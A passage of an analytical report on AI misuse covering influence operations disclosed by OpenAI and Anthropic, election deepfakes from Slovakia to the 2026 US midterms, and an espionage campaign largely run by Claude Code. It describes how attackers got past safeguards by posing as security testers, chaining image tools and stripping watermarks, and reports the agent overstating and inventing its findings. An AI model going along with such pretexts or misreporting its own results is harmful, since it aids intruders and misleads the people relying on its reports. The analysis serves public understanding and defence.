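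AI-written text probably mattered more here than in the Rybar case, though the articles still reached readers through the outlets that published them. Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which helped expose DC Weekly, told NPR that AI made the articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years ago. Nobody has compared how often editors accept such articles with and without AI, so this is an expert's judgement. It is plausible because clumsy English is more likely to make an editor reject a long article than to discredit a short comment on X.

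Fake institutions can also make propaganda look credible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that OpenAI identified the Burke Institute, which presents itself as an expert community based in Israel, as the "core" of a Russian influence operation. Another group of Russian operators claimed to run a fake think tank in Latin America that recruited unwitting researchers to interview experts. OpenAI compared this to a Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

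### The widest reach, with little AI content

The same Russian operators in Latin America ran what OpenAI considers the widest-reaching influence operation it has found. According to NPR, they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made propaganda was a minority of their work. In one report, they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War.

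A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event had taken place. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The central deception was posing as an education official, which does not require a language model.

NPR gives no rating for this case either. The politician's response would fit Category Five, and the school event could count as the "concrete action" in Category Six. But OpenAI also found that these operators took credit for events they had not caused. Press reports confirm that a school held an event and that a politician reacted, but the evidence that the operators caused the event is largely their own claim.

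### Harassment meant for a few people

In February 2026, OpenAI exposed a Chinese campaign that drew a small audience by any measure but may have done serious harm. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

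Other reports the user uploaded describe a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and experiments with Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but it found posts that matched the user's descriptions, including some with a rare hashtag against Takaichi.

Hardly anyone saw those posts. The YouTube videos about Takaichi that investigators found had at most four views each, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork, had 108. According to one of the user's own reports, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI did not give the campaign a Breakout rating.

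Much of the programme targeted individual dissidents. According to the user, operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone pictures of the activist Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. Operators also claimed to have provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI could not verify the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, and searches for Hui's name returned impostor accounts. The user also described operators posing as American immigration officials to threaten a dissident, a tactic that can work without reaching anyone else.

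*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. It proposes a framework that also covers people's individual interactions with AI and how an operation integrates into communities. The MEK campaign illustrates what the scale misses. Its AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied the writing style and held live conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic's rating of Two reflects how publicly the content spread and does not measure the danger to those people.

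### Influence sold as a service

LKM and the Istanbul company were businesses, and several other campaigns had a commercial side. A Rybar-linked user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients, and OpenAI saw a proposed budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious project. OpenAI thinks the Iranian operation was probably also for hire, though it could not identify who ran it. Anthropic found someone in Kenya using the same method to write batches of 50 tweets praising a government minister and to advertise shops.

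Hiring a contractor to run an influence campaign helps a sponsor stay hidden. Investigators can often trace accounts and websites to the company that operates them, as Anthropic did with LKM, but the contract and payments that would identify the sponsor may never pass through an AI service. Contractors also make such campaigns available to people who could not build one themselves.

Contractors have a reason to exaggerate their results. The Istanbul company's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one senior Malaysian official's account, but the company's own fake accounts generated them, and Anthropic could not verify the figures. Such a dashboard may mislead the customer more than anyone else. State employees have similar incentives when they report to their superiors, as the Russian operators' false claims of credit suggest. Success stories in an operator's chat logs are therefore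 weaker evidence of reach than view counts or published articles that an outsider can check.

### What the companies publish and what they can't follow

AI companies choose which campaigns to expose, and they may have commercial or political reasons for their choices. The clearest example is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two Chinese campaigns. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI had an interest in publicising both, because it depends on data centres and was itself a target.

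Even so, OpenAI reported that the posts had received little or no observable engagement and rated the activity Category One. That rating may be slightly too low, because OpenAI based it on one platform while reporting that the first campaign posted on several. OpenAI also acknowledged that the operators exploited existing public concerns, so its evidence gives no reason to dismiss Americans' objections to data centres as foreign propaganda.

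Most of the published campaigns failed to attract an audience, which suggests that the companies did not publish only cases that made AI look powerful. But the companies close some accounts while operators are still preparing, so some campaigns may have failed because of the ban. Anthropic says it stopped LKM before the agency could build a real audience. However, LKM had created most of its fake accounts by July 2025, and the report covers bans from December onwards, so the agency had at least four months and nearly 9,000 articles with which to attract readers.

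The companies can't follow content after it leaves their service, so they need outside evidence, which is particularly helpful for the highest-rated campaigns. All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the Central African operation and independently confirmed who was involved, and anyone could find the Godsin articles on African news sites. The companies' estimates of engagement are less certain when they rely on figures only a social media platform holds.

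The published cases exclude campaigns that neither company detected, including those run on local models, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of AI-assisted campaigns succeed. Comparisons within a single campaign, such as among the six Rybar tweets, are less affected by this gap because the successful and unsuccessful posts came from the same operators.

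## Deepfakes in elections, from Slovakia in 2023 to the US midterms of 2026

Covert operators usually struggle to find an audience, while election deepfakes often have a ready one because voters are already following the campaign and a party can pay to put a video on television. But even a deceptive deepfake may not convince many people, and those it convinces may not change how they vote. Claims that a deepfake swung an election tend to rest on evidence that it was fake and that it spread, which does not show that people believed it or changed their votes because of it.

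### A recording released before Slovakia's vote

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denied the conversation took place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law restricts election coverage in the last 48 hours, which made the recording hard to rebut. Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, then won with about 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%. Some commentators called the election the first to be swung by a deepfake.

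De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) dispute that account in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They argue that the Slovak electorate was already unusually susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation, and that politicians' role in spreading it deserves more attention than the technology does. They also point to the role of encrypted messaging apps, where outsiders can't see how many people received a recording.

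The size of Smer's lead also counts against the strong version of the claim. To turn a tie into a five-point lead, the recording would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. If one voter in five heard it, one in eight listeners would have had to switch, which is a lot for a single clip. A smaller effect could still have cost Progressive Slovakia some seats.

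Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, so the official result looked like a sudden reversal. The recording can't explain why the polls and the count differed, because it had already been circulating for two days when the people polled cast their votes. The recording was deceptive, and some people probably believed it, but there is very little evidence that it decided the election.

### President Biden's cloned voice in New Hampshire

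In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, voters received calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message told Democrats to save their vote for November, implying that they could not vote in both elections. The state's attorney general estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls went out. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, commissioned the recording. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about it. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, reports that Kramer hired a New Orleans street magician to make the audio, and that the magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1.

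The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million for faking the number that appeared on recipients' phones. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle its own case. Days after the calls, the commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls.

In the criminal case, however, a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of all the charges that reached trial, the Associated Press reported. These were 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. Kramer had testified that he meant the calls as a warning about AI. The defence also argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not approved its date, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so the acquittal doesn't establish that the call was honest. Judged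 by the call's content, this is the clearest of the election cases, because someone faked both the speaker and the caller's number and gave voters a false reason to stay at home.

Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, so the call did not change the winner. It may still have kept some people from voting, which is a harm even in a lopsided race.

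The robocall stood out in 2024 partly because nobody repeated it on that scale. Tuquero found that the year's most influential falsehoods, such as the story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio, did not depend on AI. Satire was the largest category in a Purdue University database of political deepfakes. Storm-1516, the Russian network behind DC Weekly, hired an actor to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

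### How much AI advertising ran in 2026

American campaigns became the main sponsors of political deepfakes in 2026. The best measure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on AI-made advertisements at $19.7 million or more by late May. Its September update, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), counted 164 such advertisements and just under $80 million in spending.

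By 11 October the count had reached 220 AI-generated advertisements, on which political advertisers had spent more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes 81% of the advertisements and 88% of the spending to Republican campaigns and committees. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the advertisements ran in 34 states and that Democrats paid for 12% of them.

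A later figure of $187 million is higher but less well documented. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, takes it from the journalism institute Poynter without saying who compiled it. Deck describes it as more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which fits Wesleyan's baseline of under $50,000. Deck also reports that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. The 90% is probably a share of spending, because raising the October share of advertisements from 81% to 90% would have taken about 200 new Republican advertisements in three weeks.

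The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having its staff look for AI visuals. It takes the spending on each one from estimates by AdImpact, which tracks political advertising. The group calls its totals an undercount, since good AI footage can pass unnoticed. The same method probably overstates the share of advertisements that carry a disclaimer, because labelled ones are the easiest to find. Even so, only 27% of those in the October count had one. In September, unlabelled advertisements made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so less was spent on the average labelled one.

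The count also covers any advertisement made partly with AI, which Rogelberg notes can mean a synthetic handshake in place of stock footage or an invented speech by an opponent. The $137 million therefore measures campaigns' adoption of AI, and only part of it paid for deepfakes. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put total political ad spending in the cycle at more than $7 billion by late October, which makes the AI share roughly 2%.

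The imbalance between the parties is too large for the method to explain, but Democrats used AI too. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reports that Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, used it to make a crowd look larger. Republicans also used it against each other. In a Kentucky primary, one advertisement used AI to show Representative Thomas Massie checking into a hotel with two left-wing congresswomen.

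Cost explains some of the growth. Republicans told Axios that AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). The campaigns could already attack an opponent, but AI made one style of attack affordable, which is the same kind of uplift DC Weekly got from its language model.

### The advertisements against James Talarico

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, released a video attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a lifelike fake of Talarico beaming in front of a Texas flag and reading out posts that the real Talarico wrote years ago. One calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. The fake then adds "So true. So true", a comment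 Talarico never made. The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in the lower right corner.

In June a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity published six more AI advertisements in several days. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared them with Talarico's record. In one, Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about changing the gender of "all your offspring". But Talarico had said in an interview that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another shows him laying a welcome mat at the border for men with guns. Talarico had once compared the border to a porch with a welcome mat and a lock on the door, but the advertisement omits the lock.

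An advertisement from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Texas makes it a crime to publish political deepfakes within 30 days of an election, but the committee's video and the six from Citizens for Sanity came out months before that period began.

### Whether an openly sponsored deepfake is disinformation

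The March video is clearly a deepfake, but it wasn't part of an influence operation, because the committee released it as its own work. It is harder to say whether the video was disinformation, which can include lies a party tells under its own name.

Much of the video's content is true. Talarico wrote the posts, and a narrator could have read them over a photograph without anyone calling it disinformation. The footage of him reading them is fake, which the small label discloses to anyone who notices it. If the video had contained only the posts, it would be closer to a dramatisation, though it would still mislead people who missed the label.

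The added comments change this because they present Talarico as still heartily agreeing with his old posts, which is a claim about his present views. Even with the label, viewers can't tell which words come from the posts and which the committee made up. When Reuters asked about the video, the committee's communications director said Democrats were panicking at "James Talarico's own words", although the committee had made up some of them. Intent is hard to prove, and the committee could call the additions satire. But presenting invented remarks as a man's own words is good evidence of an intention to mislead, so that part of the video fits the definition.

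A deepfake's realism doesn't reliably show how false its message is. Few viewers would have thought that Talarico really put on a dress and sang to the camera, but that advertisement misstated his policy. The March video was far more realistic, and it was mostly accurate about his posts. Both count as deepfakes because of their footage, regardless of whether their claims are true.

Other deepfakes simply invent a politician's words. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman in Georgia, made a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say of farmers, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, describes an unlabelled advertisement in which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, appears to tell New York City's mayor not to say "affordable".

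### What viewers believed

Evidence that people saw the videos is easy to find. Citizens for Sanity's advertisements gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to Tuquero. An impression is one appearance of an advertisement on a screen, so one person can account for several, and the count doesn't measure whether anyone was fooled.

A viewer may think the footage is real, or may know it is fake and still believe that Talarico holds the views in it. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an advertisement as AI may still be influenced by its false claims. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers behind the Purdue database, told Reuters that disclaimers do not seem to stop false advertisements from persuading people. If that is right, the state laws that require a label are much better at protecting voters from mistaking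 fake footage for real than from believing its false claims. By October, 30 states required some kind of disclaimer, and there was no federal rule.

In a poll for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters found it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Democrats tried to use that disapproval. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes a reply in which Talarico walks among television sets showing the attacks and denies them one by one. Another of his advertisements carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." The poll doesn't show whether this strategy worked, because people often disapprove of negative advertising but take in its message anyway.

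### Whether the advertisements changed votes

Talarico won in November, but his win doesn't show that the deepfakes failed or backfired. The effect of an advertisement is the difference between the vote with it and the vote without it, and only the first can be observed. For example, if an advertisement reduced a candidate's margin by two points and he still won by four, he would have won by six without it.

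Too much else was also happening in Texas to separate the effect of AI videos from that of ordinary commercials, the candidates' reputations and the national mood. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, advertisement spending in the race totalled about $185 million in the four weeks to 25 October, and only about 30% of it favoured the Democrat. Political strategists told Reuters that AI-generated videos could be persuasive, but strategists make advertisements for a living, so they are not neutral judges of whether the videos work.

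Better evidence would require an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned voters to see the March video, the same posts as plain text, or nothing political. Comparing the first group with the third would show the effect of the whole advertisement, and comparing the first with the second would show what the AI-generated Talarico added. A fourth group could see a version without the invented comments, to isolate the effect of those comments. The researchers would also need to ask about voting intentions again weeks later, since the persuasion experiments with chatbots found that effects can fade.

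Such experiments have to be large. Researchers would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in an evenly split vote at the usual significance level, unless they also used information about participants' earlier preferences. A one-point change could decide a close Senate race, so a small study that finds nothing wouldn't rule out an effect that matters.

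A field experiment would be even more convincing. A campaign could show an advertisement in randomly chosen areas and compare precinct results there with those elsewhere. Without randomisation, researchers could compare neighbouring counties that receive different television stations, but campaigns buy airtime where they expect it to help, which can distort the comparison.

Deepfakes have harmed candidates by making them answer for things they never said, whether or not any votes changed. Talarico used paid airtime to deny that he belonged to the Chinese Communist Party or supported sex-change surgery for children. Walker reports that Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, sent her opponent a cease-and-desist letter over a series of online AI advertisements.

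### What chatbots and image generators would produce

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested what anyone could get from popular AI tools without a campaign's money or consultants. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the tests, which Ahmed and colleagues ran between February and August 2026 and partly repeated in October.

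The testing described in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) began with text. The testers drew on the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results to put false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens to six chatbots: Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but they made smaller mistakes. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that somebody could rig an election by bribing one worker, but wrongly said that ballots are counted only when party observers are present.

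The results for pictures, video and sound were much worse. Every tool the team tested produced convincing false content. The fakes included a person pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions. Most of these aren't deepfakes in the strict sense, because they show no identifiable real person, but they would be disinformation if somebody published them as genuine.

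The safeguards that did exist were easy to get around. Runway, a video and image generator, made the requested scene of someone tampering with mail ballots but showed ordinary mail instead of ballots. The team gave that picture to Gemini, which added the ballots. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it fictional and refused to remove the watermark, but the faster version removed it on request.

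By October some safeguards had become stronger and others weaker. ChatGPT now answered the image requests with cartoons, and OpenAI had closed the gap between its fast and slow versions. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text. A test from the spring therefore does not reliably predict what a tool would do on election day.

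The team also gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with pictures they had made. A California law has since required AI companies to attach information about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools, but the chatbots still failed a repeat test after it took effect. Voters can't rely on chatbots to identify fakes, though they sometimes succeed. Tuquero reports that Gemini attributed an image depicting Talarico as a woman, posted by the governor of Texas, to Google's own AI.

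These tests show that even a curious person could get a convincing fake. They don't measure how many people did so, or whether the fakes reached anyone. The good results for text have a similar limit, because few voters were asking chatbots. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help politicians who don't use them. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

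Politicians have tried to dismiss unwelcome evidence as AI-generated. According to Tuquero's review of 2024, Donald Trump wrongly claimed that a montage of his real gaffes and a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally were made with AI. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN linked him to offensive comments on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that Robinson's explanation was nearly impossible.

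Experiments have tested whether such denials work. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno presented more than 15,000 American adults with reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim raised support for the politician when the report was in text but did little when it was on video.

That is evidence for the dividend, and it fits the Robinson case, which concerned written comments. The finding on video is reassuring but may be out of date, because the data were collected before realistic AI video was widely available, when viewers had better reason to trust what they saw. The experiments also could not show how often politicians make such denials or whether they have saved anyone's career.

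A wider loss of trust is even harder to measure. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford argues that Americans were already losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. Ridout fears that voters will decide to believe nothing. Both claims are plausible, but trust was falling before these advertisements existed, so a further fall would not by itself show that deepfakes caused it. Researchers would need to test whether people who see many deepfakes become more doubtful of real footage than similar people who see few.

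## The 2025 espionage campaign carried out largely by an AI agent

Victims of cyberattacks seldom publish what happened to them, so outsiders depend on whoever investigated. In the best-known attack by an AI agent, the investigator was the company that made the agent. Cyberattacks should otherwise be easier to document than propaganda, since a break-in does harm without persuading anybody.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group was using Claude Code, an agent built for programmers, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. The company believes this was the first documented case in which AI carried out most of a large cyberattack.

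The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four.

### The stages of the intrusion

An intrusion is a series of tasks, each of which depends on the results of the previous one. The operators had written a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, to give Claude those tasks in order, track the results and pause when a person had to make a decision.

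Human operators chose the targets and entered each organisation's name into the framework, which set Claude to work on several targets at once. The operators passed the work off as legitimate security testing, which many companies pay for.

In the next stage, reconnaissance, attackers find out which computers, services and login pages an organisation has and which of them look weak. Claude did nearly all of this, listing hundreds of services and keeping separate records for each target. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the trade publication CyberScoop that Claude then had to wait for a person to review the list (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

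Claude then looked for flaws that would let an outsider in, wrote code to exploit them, tested the code and reported the results. Once a person approved, it ran the attack and gained initial access. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude's work took one to four hours, while the person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack.

The next stage of an intrusion is to move through the network, because the first machine an intruder reaches may hold little worth stealing. Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. In one organisation it mapped the whole internal network and picked out the most valuable databases. People reviewed the credentials and decided whether Claude could enter especially sensitive systems.

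Claude had the most freedom when taking data. At one technology company, it searched the databases, copied information and sorted it by intelligence value. In a second example, this stage took Claude two to six hours. The person spent five to twenty minutes on it, presumably mostly deciding what to keep.

Claude also kept notes throughout so that another operator could take over, and in the second example it created an account that would let the intruders back in. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Closing the group's Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from a victim's network, so Anthropic's warnings to affected organisations mattered at least as much as closing the accounts. Anthropic has not named any of these organisations. The Wall Street Journal reports that some intrusions yielded sensitive information, but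 outsiders can't estimate what the thefts cost.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion rather than decisions about whom to attack and whether to proceed. It based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but published no formula.

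The figure is probably not a share of time. In both examples above, people account for only about 3 to 5 percent of the total time if we pair the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other, well below the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic attributes to them. It could be a share of tasks, but then a thousand routine checks would count for far more than a single decision to break into a government ministry.

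Anthropic has also described the figure in several ways. In the shorter announcement that accompanied the report, Anthropic wrote that AI performed 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign", which is a larger claim. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated in sworn testimony in December 2025 that the attackers automated 80 to 90 percent of the work that "previously required humans to do" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

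None of these versions seems to include building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that it was the hardest part of the system. The estimate also can't cover any work the follow-up teams did without Claude, because Anthropic would not have seen it.

The number of human decisions is also unclear. The announcement refers to "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", but Anthropic uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the work against a single target. The second meaning fits better because people had to approve each move from reconnaissance to attack. For 30 targets, that could mean well over a hundred decisions, though attempts that failed early would have needed fewer.

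Even an exact percentage would not measure uplift. Hackers have long had programs that scan networks and test passwords by the thousand, so some of what Claude did had already been automated. When the report came out, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done.

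Anthropic's other estimate comes closer to measuring uplift. Graham testified that one operator using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team, and Klein gave CyberScoop a similar number. Graham called the estimate preliminary, and it seems to be a judgement about how many people the work would have needed, since Anthropic describes no comparison with a human team. Graham also said the company had seen no new methods of attack, so the group gained speed and the ability to handle more targets at once.

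### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The scheme potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude helped break into networks, organised the stolen records, studied victims' finances to suggest a ransom and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although the report also says some exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

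In November, Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as an escalation because people had remained "very much in the loop" in the extortion case. The criminal in that case worked alongside Claude during live intrusions, while GTG-1002's framework did most of the hands-on work itself, working on several targets in parallel and stopping only for approvals.

The difference in who made the decisions is less clear. The August report says Claude made both tactical and strategic choices, including which data to take and how to word the demands. In the espionage campaign, people made the final decision about what to take. By Anthropic's account, then, the AI may have decided more of the strategy in the earlier case, even though a person directed more of the work. Both reports call the use of AI "unprecedented", so the word doesn't help much in comparing them.

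### False findings and a corrected figure

Claude's mistakes limited what GTG-1002 could automate. According to the full report, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported entering an internal system when it had not. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time saved by automation. Anthropic has not published an error rate, and its shorter announcement describes the problem more mildly than the report does, mentioning only occasional errors.

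These errors also make the records less reliable. Anthropic's investigators worked from logs in which the agent sometimes reported break-ins that had not happened, so a count of successes taken straight from those logs would have been too high. Anthropic says it validated the handful of successes it reported, which makes that number more credible than a raw count, but it has not explained how it validated them.

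Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which lowers the peak rate by a factor of hundreds or more. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, so it supports the claim that the operation was automated. But an ordinary script can easily send several requests a second, so the rate is little evidence of how much judgement Claude exercised.

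Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for the security training organisation SANS after the December hearing, repeated the figure of "thousands of requests per second" even though it had been corrected, and described the targets as American. A congressman at the hearing also described an attack on US organisations, but Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that the US government was not among the victims of a successful intrusion, and declined to say whether the group had targeted any part of it. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, which confuses the number of targets with the number of victims.

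### What the report left out

Security researchers objected most to the lack of technical evidence. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or digital fingerprints of their files. Other organisations can search their own systems for these traces, and outside experts can use them to check the investigators' conclusions. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published none, and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* adds that the company did not name any of the hacking tools Claude used.

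Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham also testified that the company had given them to partners. At least some defenders therefore received what they needed, which partly answers the complaint that the report did not help them, but private sharing does not help anyone else check the company's account.

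The Stack contrasts the report with one that Volexity, a security firm, had published a month earlier. Volexity also described hackers it linked to China, and it did publish indicators, but it had to infer that they were using language models from signs such as their pace and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic could see exactly how the group used Claude but had a much poorer view of the victims' networks. The best confirmation would be for a victim or its investigators to publish traces that matched Anthropic's logs.

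Other critics doubted that AI could have done so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asks why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and nonsense. But Anthropic's figure measures Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. Most of the attempted break-ins failed and Claude often made mistakes, so the attackers' experience may have been closer to what Tentler describes than the 90% figure suggests.

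Ars Technica also questions the value of automation with such a low success rate, and asks whether people using traditional methods would have broken into more of the targets. Nobody can tell, because there is no comparable campaign without AI. A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little of an operator's time, so a spy agency might be satisfied with four intrusions if they required only a few people.

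Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Both companies had interests at stake. Meta released open-source models, while Anthropic sells AI to defenders and advises them in its report to use more of it. Graham used the hearing to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, a case that a Chinese attack plainly strengthens. These interests are a good reason to want outside evidence, but a weaker reason to think Anthropic invented the campaign, since it also disclosed in the report that attackers got past its safeguards and that its product made up results.

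### The case for Chinese sponsorship

Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for the attribution. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

The working hours are weak evidence because they are easy to imitate. Overlapping infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the details, and Klein said some of the evidence had to stay confidential. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. When SC Media, a trade publication, examined the report, it noted that no government intelligence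 agency had publicly corroborated the attribution.

Some observers found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American service whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be caught, to show Washington what they could do. Graham testified that the group put substantial resources into avoiding detection, which suggests otherwise. Anthropic noticed the campaign about two weeks after the first confirmed attack. The operators may simply have thought that Claude Code was the best tool and that they could use it for a while before anyone noticed.

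### What has appeared since

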